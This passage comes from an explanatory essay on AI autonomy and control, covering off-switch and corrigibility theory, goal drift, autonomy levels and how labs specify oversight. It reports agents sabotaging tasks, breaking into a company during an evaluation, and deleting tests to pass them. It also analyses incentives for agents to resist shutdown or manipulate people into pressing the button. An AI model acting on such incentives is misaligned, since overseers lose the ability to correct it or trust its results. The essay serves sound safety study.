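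The follow-up changed what the experiment shows about motives more than what it shows about safety. An agent given an ambiguous instruction may still carry on when its operator wanted it to stop. The models date from 2025, so their rates of sabotage may not hold for current models.

Identifying an agent's motive is no easier outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. A brief independent investigation by METR, published that August, found that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation scored them, rather than by stealing the answers.

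### The model, the character, the run or the whole system

So far, "the model" has meant whatever has the goal, but the goal could belong to any of four things: the trained model, which stays the same across conversations; the character it presents, such as a helpful assistant with a name and a manner; a single run, with its own prompt and history; or the model together with the software that runs it.

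In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds attribute a chatbot's apparent goals to the character it is playing. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all of its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, so it had never settled on one. In the same way, a chatbot that says it wants to survive may be playing one of many characters that fit the conversation so far. Shanahan and his colleagues add that a chatbot playing such a character could still do harm if it can send emails or spend money.

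In February 2026 Anthropic developed a related idea in *The persona selection model*. On this account, a model learns to simulate many characters as it learns to predict text. Later training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits explain much of the behavior users see. This would help explain why a model that Betley and colleagues trained to write insecure code also behaved badly in unrelated areas. An Assistant that writes insecure code without saying so is probably the sort of character who would do other bad things. Anthropic left open how complete the account is, and in particular whether the network that simulates the Assistant could have goals of its own.

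Graham and colleagues found that such retrained models often have no settled character to select. When they asked a model trained on insecure code "Who are you? Describe yourself" 20 times, it claimed five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 claimed the same one every time. Other researchers had described a model trained on individually harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography as adopting a Hitler persona. Graham and colleagues found that this model was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when it was asked about itself. It seems to bring up Hitler whatever the question is about, unlike an actor, who knows which character is his. The character is therefore a better candidate for the part that pursues goals when training has made that character stable than when researchers have retrained the model on a narrow set of examples.

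Other evidence points to the whole system. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents more than 18,000 times on four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images. They varied what the agent was told, whether it kept its reasoning, how firmly it was prompted to check its answer, how much time it had, and which of three sizes of Qwen3.5 it ran on. What the agent was told affected its results more than any of the other factors, including model size. About 54% of the variation in scores occurred between runs of the same set-up.

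They found that asking agents to verify their answers hardly changed how the agents checked them, even when the prompt told them not to submit an answer without convincing evidence, but giving them a dedicated verification tool changed it substantially. Everitt and colleagues treated a model's failure to take enough measurements as a sign of how goal-directed the model was, and tested models without an elaborate runtime. If a tool can make an agent more careful, some of that goal-directedness belongs to the system around the model. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* similarly warns that a poor runtime can make a model look less capable than it is, so that a small repair to the runtime leads to a sudden improvement.

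### One transcript, four readings

The choice between these candidates can change what we conclude from an experiment. In one condition of *Inherited Goal Drift*, a strong model takes over the simulated hedge fund partway through and receives the transcript of a weaker agent that has already drifted away from maximising profit. Models that had resisted pressure to drift when working from their own history often adopted the weaker agent's drift and did not correct it.

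| If the goal belongs to | The experiment shows that |
|---|---|
| The trained model | Training gave it no fixed commitment to the goal in its instructions. The same model kept the goal with one history and dropped it with another. |
| The character | The character may not have changed at all. The transcript portrays a trader who has stopped putting profit first, and the model went on playing that trader. |
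| The single run | The weaker agent's run drifted. The new run inherited a misleading record and may never have pursued profit in the first place. |
| Model and runtime together | The researchers altered the agent itself, because its stored history is part of it. |

A human fund manager who took over a colleague's portfolio would know that she hadn't made the earlier trades, and she would probably ask about any that didn't fit her instructions. The model may be unable to distinguish another agent's earlier actions from its own, because the transcripts can look exactly the same.

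Researchers could test how much this matters by labelling the transcript as another agent's work. If the model then went back to maximising profit, it had probably been acting consistently with what looked like its own past, which would favour the explanation based on character. If it kept drifting, it was probably continuing a pattern regardless of whose it was, as we would expect from Arike and colleagues' results.

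The readings also suggest different repairs. Someone who thinks the goal belongs to the model will want to retrain the model to follow its instructions whatever the transcript contains, though an agent that never drifts may also be harder to correct when its instructions are wrong. Someone who thinks the goal belongs to the whole system can leave the model unchanged and have the runtime restate the goal, or remove the old trades, whenever one agent hands over to another.

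### Agency as something people attribute

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, would reject all four candidates. They argue that agency is a status that people give one another, and sometimes give machines, in the course of social life, rather than a property of an individual system. On their view, it makes no sense to say that AI systems have "increasing agency", as Chan and colleagues do. They think researchers should instead ask when people start to treat a system as an agent, and what follows.

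They draw their evidence from sociology and anthropology. In some languages, including Samoan, speakers mark the one who performs an action with a special ending or particle, so anthropologists can observe whom and what people treat as agents in different situations. People who speak the same language can also disagree. In a 2024 study by Anicker and Flaßhoff, some people regarded a chatbot as an agent after talking to it and others did not.

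People also disagree about whether fish feel pain, so this kind of disagreement doesn't show that there is no fact of the matter. The question is whether agency is more like money, which is money only because people treat it that way, or more like a fever, which a patient has whether or not anyone notices. Much of the evidence on goal pursuit concerns facts that don't depend on observers. GPT-OSS-20B moved towards the useless key however its observers described it, and a theory on which only the description matters couldn't have predicted this.

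Timaite and Castelle are much more convincing about accountability, which does depend on what people agree to recognise. They point out that companies have an incentive to present their products as agents, because blame can then pass from the company to the product. For example, if the hedge fund lost money after the handover, its operator could easily say that the agent had drifted, although the operator's own software had given the agent a faulty transcript and nobody had checked it.

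## Whether one can coherently want an AI system to be both autonomous and controlled

An operator who checked everything a trading agent read and did would save little by using it. People delegate work because they lack the time, speed or skill to do it themselves, and for the same reasons they often can't check how somebody else does it. So it can seem incoherent to want an AI system to be both autonomous and controlled.

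### The case for incoherence

Chai and Railton point out that driverless taxis could never serve the public efficiently if riders had to specify every action on the way. When a rider asks for the railway station, the taxi makes thousands of decisions about speed, lanes and gaps in the traffic. She could not have listed them in advance, and she can't judge most of them as they happen. The argument for incoherence goes like this:

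1. An autonomous system is useful because it makes decisions that its principal could not have specified in advance or checked in time.
2. Someone controls a decision only if she can specify it in advance or check it in time.
3. So the principal doesn't control the decisions that make the system useful.

The argument seems to get stronger as systems improve, because each situation the taxi learns to handle without instructions is one more that the rider doesn't control. Hiring an expert to watch the taxi wouldn't help much, since an expert who could judge every decision in time could drive the taxi instead.

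The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 2 is too strict. A rider who can't judge a lane change can still tell whether she has reached the station. She can end the trip early, or use a company whose cars give cyclists plenty of room. These all give her power over what the taxi does, and we would ordinarily call that control. The word "autonomous" is just as loose, so we have to ask which kind of autonomy someone wants to combine with which kind of control.

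### Three kinds of autonomy and four kinds of control

A system may be autonomous in that it works unsupervised, chooses how to reach a goal, or chooses its own goals. These kinds of autonomy don't always occur together. For example, a lift works unsupervised without choosing anything.

A principal may control a system by approving each step, or by being able to intervene or stop it. She may also have control because the system's conduct follows her reasons, so that it would act differently if she had reason to want something different. Finally, the system may restrain itself, but this gives the principal control only if she is partly responsible for that restraint, for example because she trained the system or chose it for its restraint.

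In the table, a pair is contradictory if no system could have both, and competing if more of one tends to leave less of the other.

| | Working unsupervised | Choosing means | Choosing ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approving each step** | Contradictory: if someone approves every step, the taxi is under supervision | Competing: the taxi can propose a route and wait, but it can't wait for permission to brake | Competing: the taxi could pick a destination, but only one that the company would accept |
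| **Being able to intervene or stop** | Competing: a remote operator can stop the taxi, but has to notice the trouble in time | Compatible: the taxi picks its lane and the rider keeps a stop button, as long as disabling the button isn't one of the means it may choose | Competing: a taxi set on a destination of its own has a reason to avoid being stopped |
| **Conduct that follows the principal's reasons** | Compatible: the taxi can respond to the rider's reasons whether or not she is watching | Compatible: her reasons guide its choice of means | Contradictory: if the destination changes whenever her reasons do, the taxi isn't choosing it |
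| **The system's own self-restraint** | Compatible: a taxi can keep to the speed limit when nobody is looking | Compatible: restraint rules out some means, such as driving on the pavement | Compatible: people with goals of their own restrain themselves too, though this may give the principal little control |

Most people who want a taxi to be both autonomous and controlled want it to work unsupervised and choose its own means. They also want to be able to stop it, and they want it to follow their reasons. The wish is coherent because neither kind of autonomy contradicts either kind of control, although one of these pairs competes in practice. That a system could have both features in a pair doesn't mean anyone knows how to build it or how to tell whether they have succeeded.

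### Whether more autonomy means more risk

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the more control people give up to a system, the more risk they face. They rank AI systems by how much the model determines what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between two branches, chooses which function to run and with what inputs, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code, and they consider the system to be in control.

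Mitchell and colleagues then examine how accuracy, privacy, safety and other values are affected as systems move up the scale of autonomy. Some benefits grow, because a more autonomous system can help with more tasks. But mistakes also compound over many steps, and a user who lets an agent shop from her bank account also makes it possible for the agent to empty the account. At the lower levels, developers control what code an agent can use, so they can block it from contacting third parties, but they can't foresee everything an agent might do with code it writes itself. Mitchell and colleagues therefore favour semi-autonomous systems, which leave some control with people.

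Mitchell and colleagues support this with an incident from 1980, when computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example is persuasive because those people had independent evidence and time to examine it. A rider with half a second to approve a taxi's emergency stop has neither, and waiting for her answer would make the taxi more dangerous. Cases like this, where human involvement adds to the risk, are the hardest problem for their position.

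Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, blames a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed in 1978 for the idea of a trade-off between automation and human control. At the first level, the computer offers no help. At the fifth, it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at the sixth it gives the person a limited time to veto the action. At the tenth, it decides everything and ignores the person. On a scale like this, automation can increase only if human control decreases.

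Shneiderman puts automation and human control on separate axes, so a device can have a lot of both. A surgical robot is highly automated, and it gives the surgeon finer control by letting her make precise cuts in places that are hard to reach. He also thinks a system can have too much of either. Boeing's designers believed the automatic flight-control system on the 737 MAX could not fail. The manual didn't mention the system, and pilots had no training in how to override it. People can also have too much control, which is why some cars won't start until the driver passes a breath test.

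But the surgical robot combines high automation with high control because the surgeon and the robot have different tasks. The surgeon decides where to cut, and the robot makes the movement precise. The more of any single decision the machine makes, the less is left for the person, as Sheridan and Verplank's scale implies. Shneiderman accepts that airbags and pacemakers leave no time for human control. His two axes work best when designers can choose in advance which decisions the person will make, which is harder with an agent that keeps facing decisions nobody expected.

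Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, also separate autonomy from ability. They define an agent's autonomy as how far its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement, and they distinguish five levels by the user's role:

| Level | The user's role | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plan the work and call on the agent for help |
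| 2 | Collaborator | Share the work, edit what the agent produces and take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Give feedback, pause the agent and ask for changes, perhaps without being able to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Approve important actions and help when the agent gets stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Read the activity log and use an emergency off-switch |

They illustrate all five levels with the same model and tools, and the same request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 2, the user might do the data analysis herself. At level 4, the agent chooses the datasets and the report's format, and asks her only to confirm the format or supply a password. Developers could choose to have even a very capable agent operate at level 1, so making an agent more capable doesn't require giving it more autonomy.

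The weak point is level 4, because a user who approves requests all day may stop reading them. Feng and colleagues treat this as an open question, and add that an agent with bad aims might exploit the user's inattention. They also note that an agent that can do something dangerous after one careless click is about as risky as one that needs no click.

Their proposed test for autonomy doesn't fully separate autonomy from ability either. It measures the least human involvement an agent needs to reach a set success rate, and rates an agent that needs none at level 5. A clumsy agent built to run entirely by itself would get a lower level because it fails without help, even though nobody would supervise it in use.

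Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish a system's autonomy from its reach, meaning what it can perceive and affect, but argue that designers can't set the two independently. The less available people are to correct a system's mistakes, the less power it can safely have. In one of their examples, a system scans new legislation around the clock and posts summaries to an internal page. It can run almost unattended because it can't change any official record. Another system can change official records or send formal notices, but only when a person triggers each step. A system that files contracts without approval combines high autonomy with long reach, and Safin and Balta think it faces the highest barriers to practical use.

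A made-up example shows why this matters to Mitchell and colleagues' claim. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day and gets two wrong. If it makes final payments and a bored supervisor catches one of the errors, the other might cost $1,000. If it works unsupervised but can only prepare drafts, both errors get through, but each might cost only $20 to correct. The unsupervised agent does less damage even though it has more autonomy. Autonomy increases risk if everything else stays the same, but designers can also change what the agent can do. For example, a taxi company can limit its unsupervised cars to 10 mph on a quiet campus.

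### Control through reasons

Diplomats and campaigners worried about autonomous weapons began to ask for "meaningful human control" because having a person somewhere in the process was not enough. In the extreme case, that person might press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists the difficulties such a person faces, including incomplete information, too little time and a tendency to accept whatever the machine proposes.

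*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives an account of control that allows a system to be both highly autonomous and under control. The account starts from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. According to the summary in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025), a person is responsible for an outcome under this theory if she could recognise the relevant reasons and act on them, and if the process that led to her decision was really her own. A brainwashed person, for instance, might not meet the second condition.

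Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt these requirements to people who act through machines. Their "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Their "tracing" condition requires that we can trace what the system does to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who is in a position to understand what the system can do and to appreciate her responsibility for it.

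Kozlovski imagines a passenger who wants to get home in time for a football match but also wants to arrive alive, so a car that follows his reasons won't take corners at high speed. It should also obey traffic laws, even if he wouldn't mind skipping a stop sign. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that this kind of control depends mainly on whether the car's behaviour would change with people's reasons, and less on whether anyone is operating it. A taxi that nobody touches can therefore be under better control than one whose safety driver accepts everything it does. Autonomy and control can increase together, since a taxi that gets better at detecting ice will serve its passenger's reasons better.

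The tracing condition prevents companies from simply naming someone to take the blame. In 2018 a self-driving car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, with a test driver inside. Kozlovski says the company would have to train the driver suitably and design the system so that she could realistically act on her responsibility, not just call her responsible.

Deciding whose reasons the taxi should follow is harder. A rider may want to hurry while the company wants to save its tyres. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) distinguishes between moral reasons, such as respecting regulations, strategic reasons, such as getting home, and tactical and operational reasons, which concern overtaking and steering. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) adds that a car may respond more to its driver or more to people further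 up the chain of design and operation.

Kozlovski's own objection is that even one person's reasons may not determine what the system does. Suppose one route is five minutes faster, another passes fewer schools, and neither is better overall. The taxi still has to take one, and the rider's reasons don't explain why it took that one and not the other.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) raises the most serious objection, which is that some reasons may be reasons for everybody. If a child runs into the road, the danger to her is a reason for the rider, the company and a stranger on the pavement to want the taxi to brake. The taxi's braking shows that it responds to a good reason, but not that it responds to any particular person's reasons, so we can't infer from it who is in control or who is responsible.

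I think responsiveness to reasons isn't enough for control. If a taxi always did what its owner had most reason to want, but nobody could stop, reprogram or redirect it, it would be odd to say that the owner controlled it. If someone could also change what the taxi responds to, we could say whose control it was under. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were right that the causal power to intervene isn't sufficient for control, but some causal power still seems necessary.

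### Control as self-control

Chai and Railton doubt that human control should be the aim. They write that the usual talk of keeping machines under control starts to sound authoritarian if AI agents are going to live among us. They compare the problem to raising a child. Parents can't always be present, so a child becomes safe only by learning to regulate her own behaviour. She also shouldn't obey every adult, because some are mistaken or abusive. From about three or four, children in a range of cultures begin to resist requests they consider harmful or unfair.

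A self-driving taxi that does whatever its owner wants will be dangerous if the owner wants to run somebody over. Chai and Railton would therefore have AI agents follow widely accepted principles, such as those against coercion, deception and one-sided harm. The agents would also need to judge how the principles apply, which they would have to learn partly through experience, as children do.

One might object that a machine can't exercise self-control in the moral sense. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, uses Fischer and Ravizza's theory to argue that the autonomy required for moral agency is very different from a system's ability to operate by itself. On her view, only persons, who communicate with one another and hold each other to account, can properly meet the theory's conditions. Chai and Railton can accept this, since they think the law could regulate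 AI agents much as it already regulates companies. A taxi that reliably won't drive at people is safer even if it lacks self-control in the moral sense.

The harder objection to Chai and Railton is that the same independence can produce good and bad refusals. We want the taxi to refuse to drive at a pedestrian, but not to refuse to take a smoker to the tobacconist because it has concluded that smoking is bad for him. Good judgement would distinguish these cases, but we wanted control because the taxi's judgement might not be good. Chai and Railton acknowledge that the comparison with children is weakest here. Evolution favoured helpful emotions and dispositions in humans over a very long time, and AI systems have no comparable inheritance, although they learn from data that people produced.

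Some suggest that AI agents will have their own reasons to accept shared rules. An agent powerful enough to dominate everyone else would threaten other AI agents' goals as well as ours, so they should want to help prevent this. This is the idea of a social contract, in which everyone gains by accepting limits that also bind the others. But it works best among parties who can hurt or help one another. A group of AI agents could agree on rules that protected only themselves, and an agent strong enough to have nothing to fear would gain little from any agreement.

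### Doing without agency

We could avoid these problems by not building agents. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and answer questions but would not pursue goals. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, such a system would state how uncertain it was and could also act as a safeguard on AI systems that do act. People would keep the authority to act on its answers. In the taxi example, a human would drive, and the system might warn her that the bridge ahead was probably icy.

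The proposal is attractive where people have time to think, as in most scientific research. But it removes the autonomy that makes a driverless taxi useful. Even where advice is enough, *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that control can "leak" through recommendations. A driver who has followed ten thousand good instructions will probably follow the next one without thinking, so the adviser will in effect be steering the car. A consistent error in its advice could then do harm on a large scale, even though the adviser has no goals of its own.

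Developers may instead keep moving control from the runtime into the model, as *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts. People outside the model would then have fewer places to inspect or block what it does.

### Doctors, employees and speed limits

A patient under anaesthetic can't specify or check anything her surgeon does, but she can coherently want the surgeon to use independent judgement and stay within what she agreed to. This is a counterexample to the argument for incoherence, which implies that she is confused. She consented to one operation and not another, she could have asked for a second opinion, and the surgeon can lose her licence. So a principal's inability to check an expert's decisions isn't a new problem, and people have found ways to live with it.

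Economists call this the principal-agent problem. An agent knows or does things that the principal can't observe, and wants something slightly different from what the principal wants. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling divide the cost of delegating into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the loss that remains after both. A sensible principal accepts imperfect control once more monitoring would cost more than it saved.

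She can also gain control over decisions she can't check. A simple version of a model associated with the economist Bengt Holmström shows this. Suppose the right speed for the road conditions is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 60 mph. The taxi can see the conditions and the company can't, but the taxi prefers to go 8 mph faster than the right speed. The loss is the square of the difference between the actual speed and the right one.

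| The company's rule | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Always drive at 40 mph | 40²/12, or about 133 |
| Choose any speed | 8², or 64 |
| Choose any speed up to 52 mph | About 47 |

Letting the taxi choose its speed is better than fixing it as long as the taxi's bias is below about 11.5 mph, because the benefit of its information about the road outweighs the harm from its bias. Letting it choose up to a limit is better still, and the company can improve the taxi's choices this way without knowing the right speed for any trip. The limit makes the taxi slightly too slow on the clearest roads, but it reduces the excess speed on somewhat worse ones.

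Some other difficulties with AI also arise in employment. In 1991 Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that if a firm rewards the part of a job it can measure, employees may neglect the rest. A driver paid by the trip may drive carelessly, much as a coding agent rewarded for passing tests may delete the tests.

The company can choose a limit of 52 mph only if it knows that the taxi likes to go 8 mph too fast. Unlike an employer of human drivers, it may not know this. Most drivers want money and free time and don't want to die, so an employer has a rough idea of what they want. Developers try to shape what a trained model wants, but they can't assume they have succeeded. The calculation also assumes that the limit holds. That is reasonable if the motor physically can't exceed 52 mph, but less so if the agent can write code and find a way around the limit.

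The ordinary sanctions don't work on AI systems either. A surgeon fears losing her licence, but we have no reason to suppose a taxi's software fears anything. Bryson, in *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, defines trust as a relation between peers in which one party doesn't micromanage the other, even though the other could let it down. She thinks robots aren't our peers, and that we should build systems to hold powerful organisations accountable instead of trusting them. On this view, the rider's relationship is with the taxi company, which can lose money and customers.

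Another difference is that copies of an AI system share its mistakes. Suppose that each of 1,000 human drivers has a 1-in-1,000 chance of misreading a new road sign. On average, one of them will misread it, and the others will notice the accident. If 1,000 taxis run the same software, and the software has the same chance of misreading the sign, the average number of mistakes is still one, but either every taxi will make the mistake or none will. Copying also has advantages over employing people, since the company can test the software on thousands of simulated roads before anyone rides in a taxi, and can correct every car at once.

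### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, and both combine several kinds of control. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic relies mostly on good values and judgement, with a few absolute rules. This is close to Chai and Railton's position. But for the current period of AI development, Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight. Claude may object to an instruction and refuse to help, as a conscientious objector would, but it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, or resist being shut down or retrained.

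If the taxi worked this way, it would refuse to drive into a crowd, but it would not lock its doors against the technicians who came to switch it off. Anthropic gives Claude values and still asks it to let people override them because training is imperfect and may have given Claude bad values without anyone noticing, Claude included. Even if Claude were right to resist in some case, people would have no way of knowing this. I find this a convincing answer to the charge of inconsistency, because a system that lets people stop it even when it is right can also be stopped when it is wrong. Being stopped usually does less harm than acting on bad values, though it could do more if, for example, the taxi were on a level crossing.

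Claude's willingness to be stopped comes from the same training as its values, so if that training went badly wrong, both might fail together. The constitution therefore can't replace controls that don't depend on either, such as a runtime that withholds permissions.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to control through the principal's reasons. It sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, then developers' instructions, then users'. The model may pursue only the goals that these rules and instructions entail, and it must not treat its own survival or the acquisition of resources as an end in itself. For longer tasks, OpenAI asks the model to stay within an agreed scope that covers which sub-goals it may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask.

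The chain of command makes clear whose reasons the system should follow. If the rider wants to speed and the company forbids it, the taxi doesn't speed. But no set of instructions covers everything, and OpenAI also expects its models to work out what people intend. A rider who says "as fast as you can" doesn't mean that the taxi should frighten cyclists. Recognising this takes much of the judgement that Anthropic tries to cultivate directly.

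The choice between the two approaches depends partly on which failure is more likely. If training often produces subtly wrong values, it is safer to tie a model closely to its instructions. If models often meet situations that nobody wrote a rule for, a model with little besides its instructions will have less to guide it.

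## What formal models and deployed systems show about autonomy and control

Anthropic asks Claude to let people stop it even when Claude is right. Most software has no way to prevent people from stopping it. A more capable agent might have a way, and its goals would then affect whether it used it. Researchers have used small mathematical models to work out when such an agent would have a reason not to disable its off switch.

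### When deferring pays

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action. The robot can act at once, disabling its off switch if necessary; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

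Suppose the robot assigns a 60% probability to the action being worth +10 to the human and a 40% probability to it being worth −12. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 on average. A human who never made mistakes would allow the action only if it was good, so waiting for her decision would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

Real people do make mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

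0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 12 × *e* = 6 − 10.8*e*.

This is more than 1.2 as long as *e* is below about 0.44, so a supervisor who is wrong two times in five is still worth asking. But a robot that is certain the action is worth +10 expects 10 from acting and only 10 × (1 − *e*) from waiting. It loses by deferring to anyone who ever makes a mistake. Between these cases, the robot tolerates less human error as it grows more confident:

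| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Deferring pays if she errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.2 | 6 | 44% of the time |
| 90% | 7.8 | 9 | 12% of the time |
| 99% | 9.78 | 9.9 | 1.2% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. The human allows an action worth *U* to her with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means she makes more mistakes. If β is 5, she blocks our good action 12% of the time and allows the bad one 8% of the time, which makes waiting worth about 4.9. At the other extreme, a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer him an off switch, because there is no doubt about what the car should do and his judgement is poor.

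This kind of deference depends on the robot being uncertain about what the human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a human who first communicates her preferences to the robot. If she is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

A robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants does less good, though, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes choosing how uncertain to make the robot as a fine balance, because a robot that is too uncertain will always ask and be too inefficient to be useful.

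The result also depends on several assumptions. Waiting for the human must do no harm, but a taxi about to hit something can't safely wait. The human's choice must depend on what is good for her. If only lightning could trigger the off switch, the robot would have no reason to protect it. She must also be the robot's only source of information about its objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot could learn more elsewhere, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

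The off-switch argument works only if the system's uncertainty extends to its method of finding out what people want. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had already described a hypothetical case in which programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The system might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would try to find out. But it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because its uncertainty doesn't extend to whether satisfaction is the right goal.

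### Putting the right price on shutdown

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. They studied a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button, and wanted it to meet five conditions:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It builds helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
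5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

The agent that Soares and colleagues model picks whichever action has the highest expected utility. If it gets one set of scores for doing its job and another for shutting down when someone presses a button, it can have a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose a self-driving taxi expects 10 points from its ordinary work. If shutting down earns it only 2, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If shutting down earns it 20, it has a reason to get people to press the button, perhaps by driving badly on purpose. Soares and colleagues prove that there is always a shutdown score below which the agent has a reason to prevent a press, and one above which it has a reason to cause a press, when doing so means giving up some utility.

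Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a guard with his finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system if it turns against people. The system would ordinarily have a reason to take control of the detonator or the guard, so Armstrong proposes making it indifferent to whether the guard sets off the detonator. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives compensation when someone presses its shutdown button, so that it expects exactly as much utility as it would have if nobody had pressed it. They prove that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't give up any of its ordinary goal to change the chance of a press.

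The compensation also removes any reason for the agent to keep shutdown working. Suppose the agent writes software for the heavy machinery on a building site. It won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines obey the button, because the compensation cancels whatever it would lose if they didn't. *Human Control* (2023) accounts for this problem by distinguishing an agent's decision to obey from whether the system and its subagents have shut down.

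The agent can also gain by arranging its own shutdown. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 points on average from watching the coin. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent would expect 10 points without a press, and the compensation would give it 10 after a press too. The agent therefore builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its button might do something destructive after bad luck to make people press it.

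These results show that one natural way of combining two goals fails, but they don't rule out others. Soares and colleagues suggest that a solution may have to abandon utility maximisation.

### What Thornley proves

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, covers a wider class of agents, because he assumes only that their preferences meet certain conditions. In his basic case, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only how likely a press is. He assumes that:

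- its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available;
- if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C;
- it prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects;
- it doesn't care how probability is divided between prospects that it likes equally;
- it thinks at least one step ahead;
- it doesn't care, in itself, whether it has tampered with the button.

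If such an agent prefers staying on to shutting down, it will reliably try to keep the shutdown button from being pressed, and if it prefers shutting down, it will try to get the button pressed. The proof relies mostly on the agent's ability to change the probability of a press. For example, if people will press the button half the time when the agent leaves it alone, but a tenth of the time when it interferes, an agent that prefers staying on improves its chances by interfering.

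Thornley shows that an agent with complete preferences is hard to make indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed. Complete preferences mean that, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. He imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it finds 3 facts in a short run exactly as good as 2 in a long run, then it must prefer 4 in a short run to 2 in a long one. Each short run can therefore equal at most one long run, so the agent can find at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs equal. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to want the button pressed or left alone.

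An agent may even give up some immediate progress toward its goal to prevent a shutdown. To be useful, a fact-finding agent should be willing to give up 50 facts now to find 101 at the next step. Thornley proves that, on modest further assumptions, it will also give up 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. A more patient agent will give up more, which makes it more useful but also harder to stop.

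An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions, so the theorems are most useful for identifying where to look for a solution.

| Proposal | What it gives up | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Train the agent to dislike tampering | The agent's indifference to tampering in itself | It may learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering that came up in training, or its dislike may be too weak |
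| Utility indifference | Preferences that don't depend on the available options | The agent neglects its helpers' off switches and may arrange its own shutdown |
| Make the agent impatient | Its willingness to wait for larger gains | It becomes less useful |
| Leave gaps in its preferences | Completeness | It may pass up the benefits of a longer run |
| Make it want to shut down | The requirement that it not cause its own shutdown | It may manipulate people into shutting it down |
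| Make it uncertain about what people want | The assumption that its choice affects only the chance of a press | It may override people who make mistakes |

The theorem doesn't apply to the off-switch game because the human's choice carries information. If a taxi leaves its switch working and the rider doesn't use it, the taxi learns that she probably wants the trip. It would learn nothing by disabling the switch and continuing. Thornley's basic case treats these two ways of continuing the trip as equally good.

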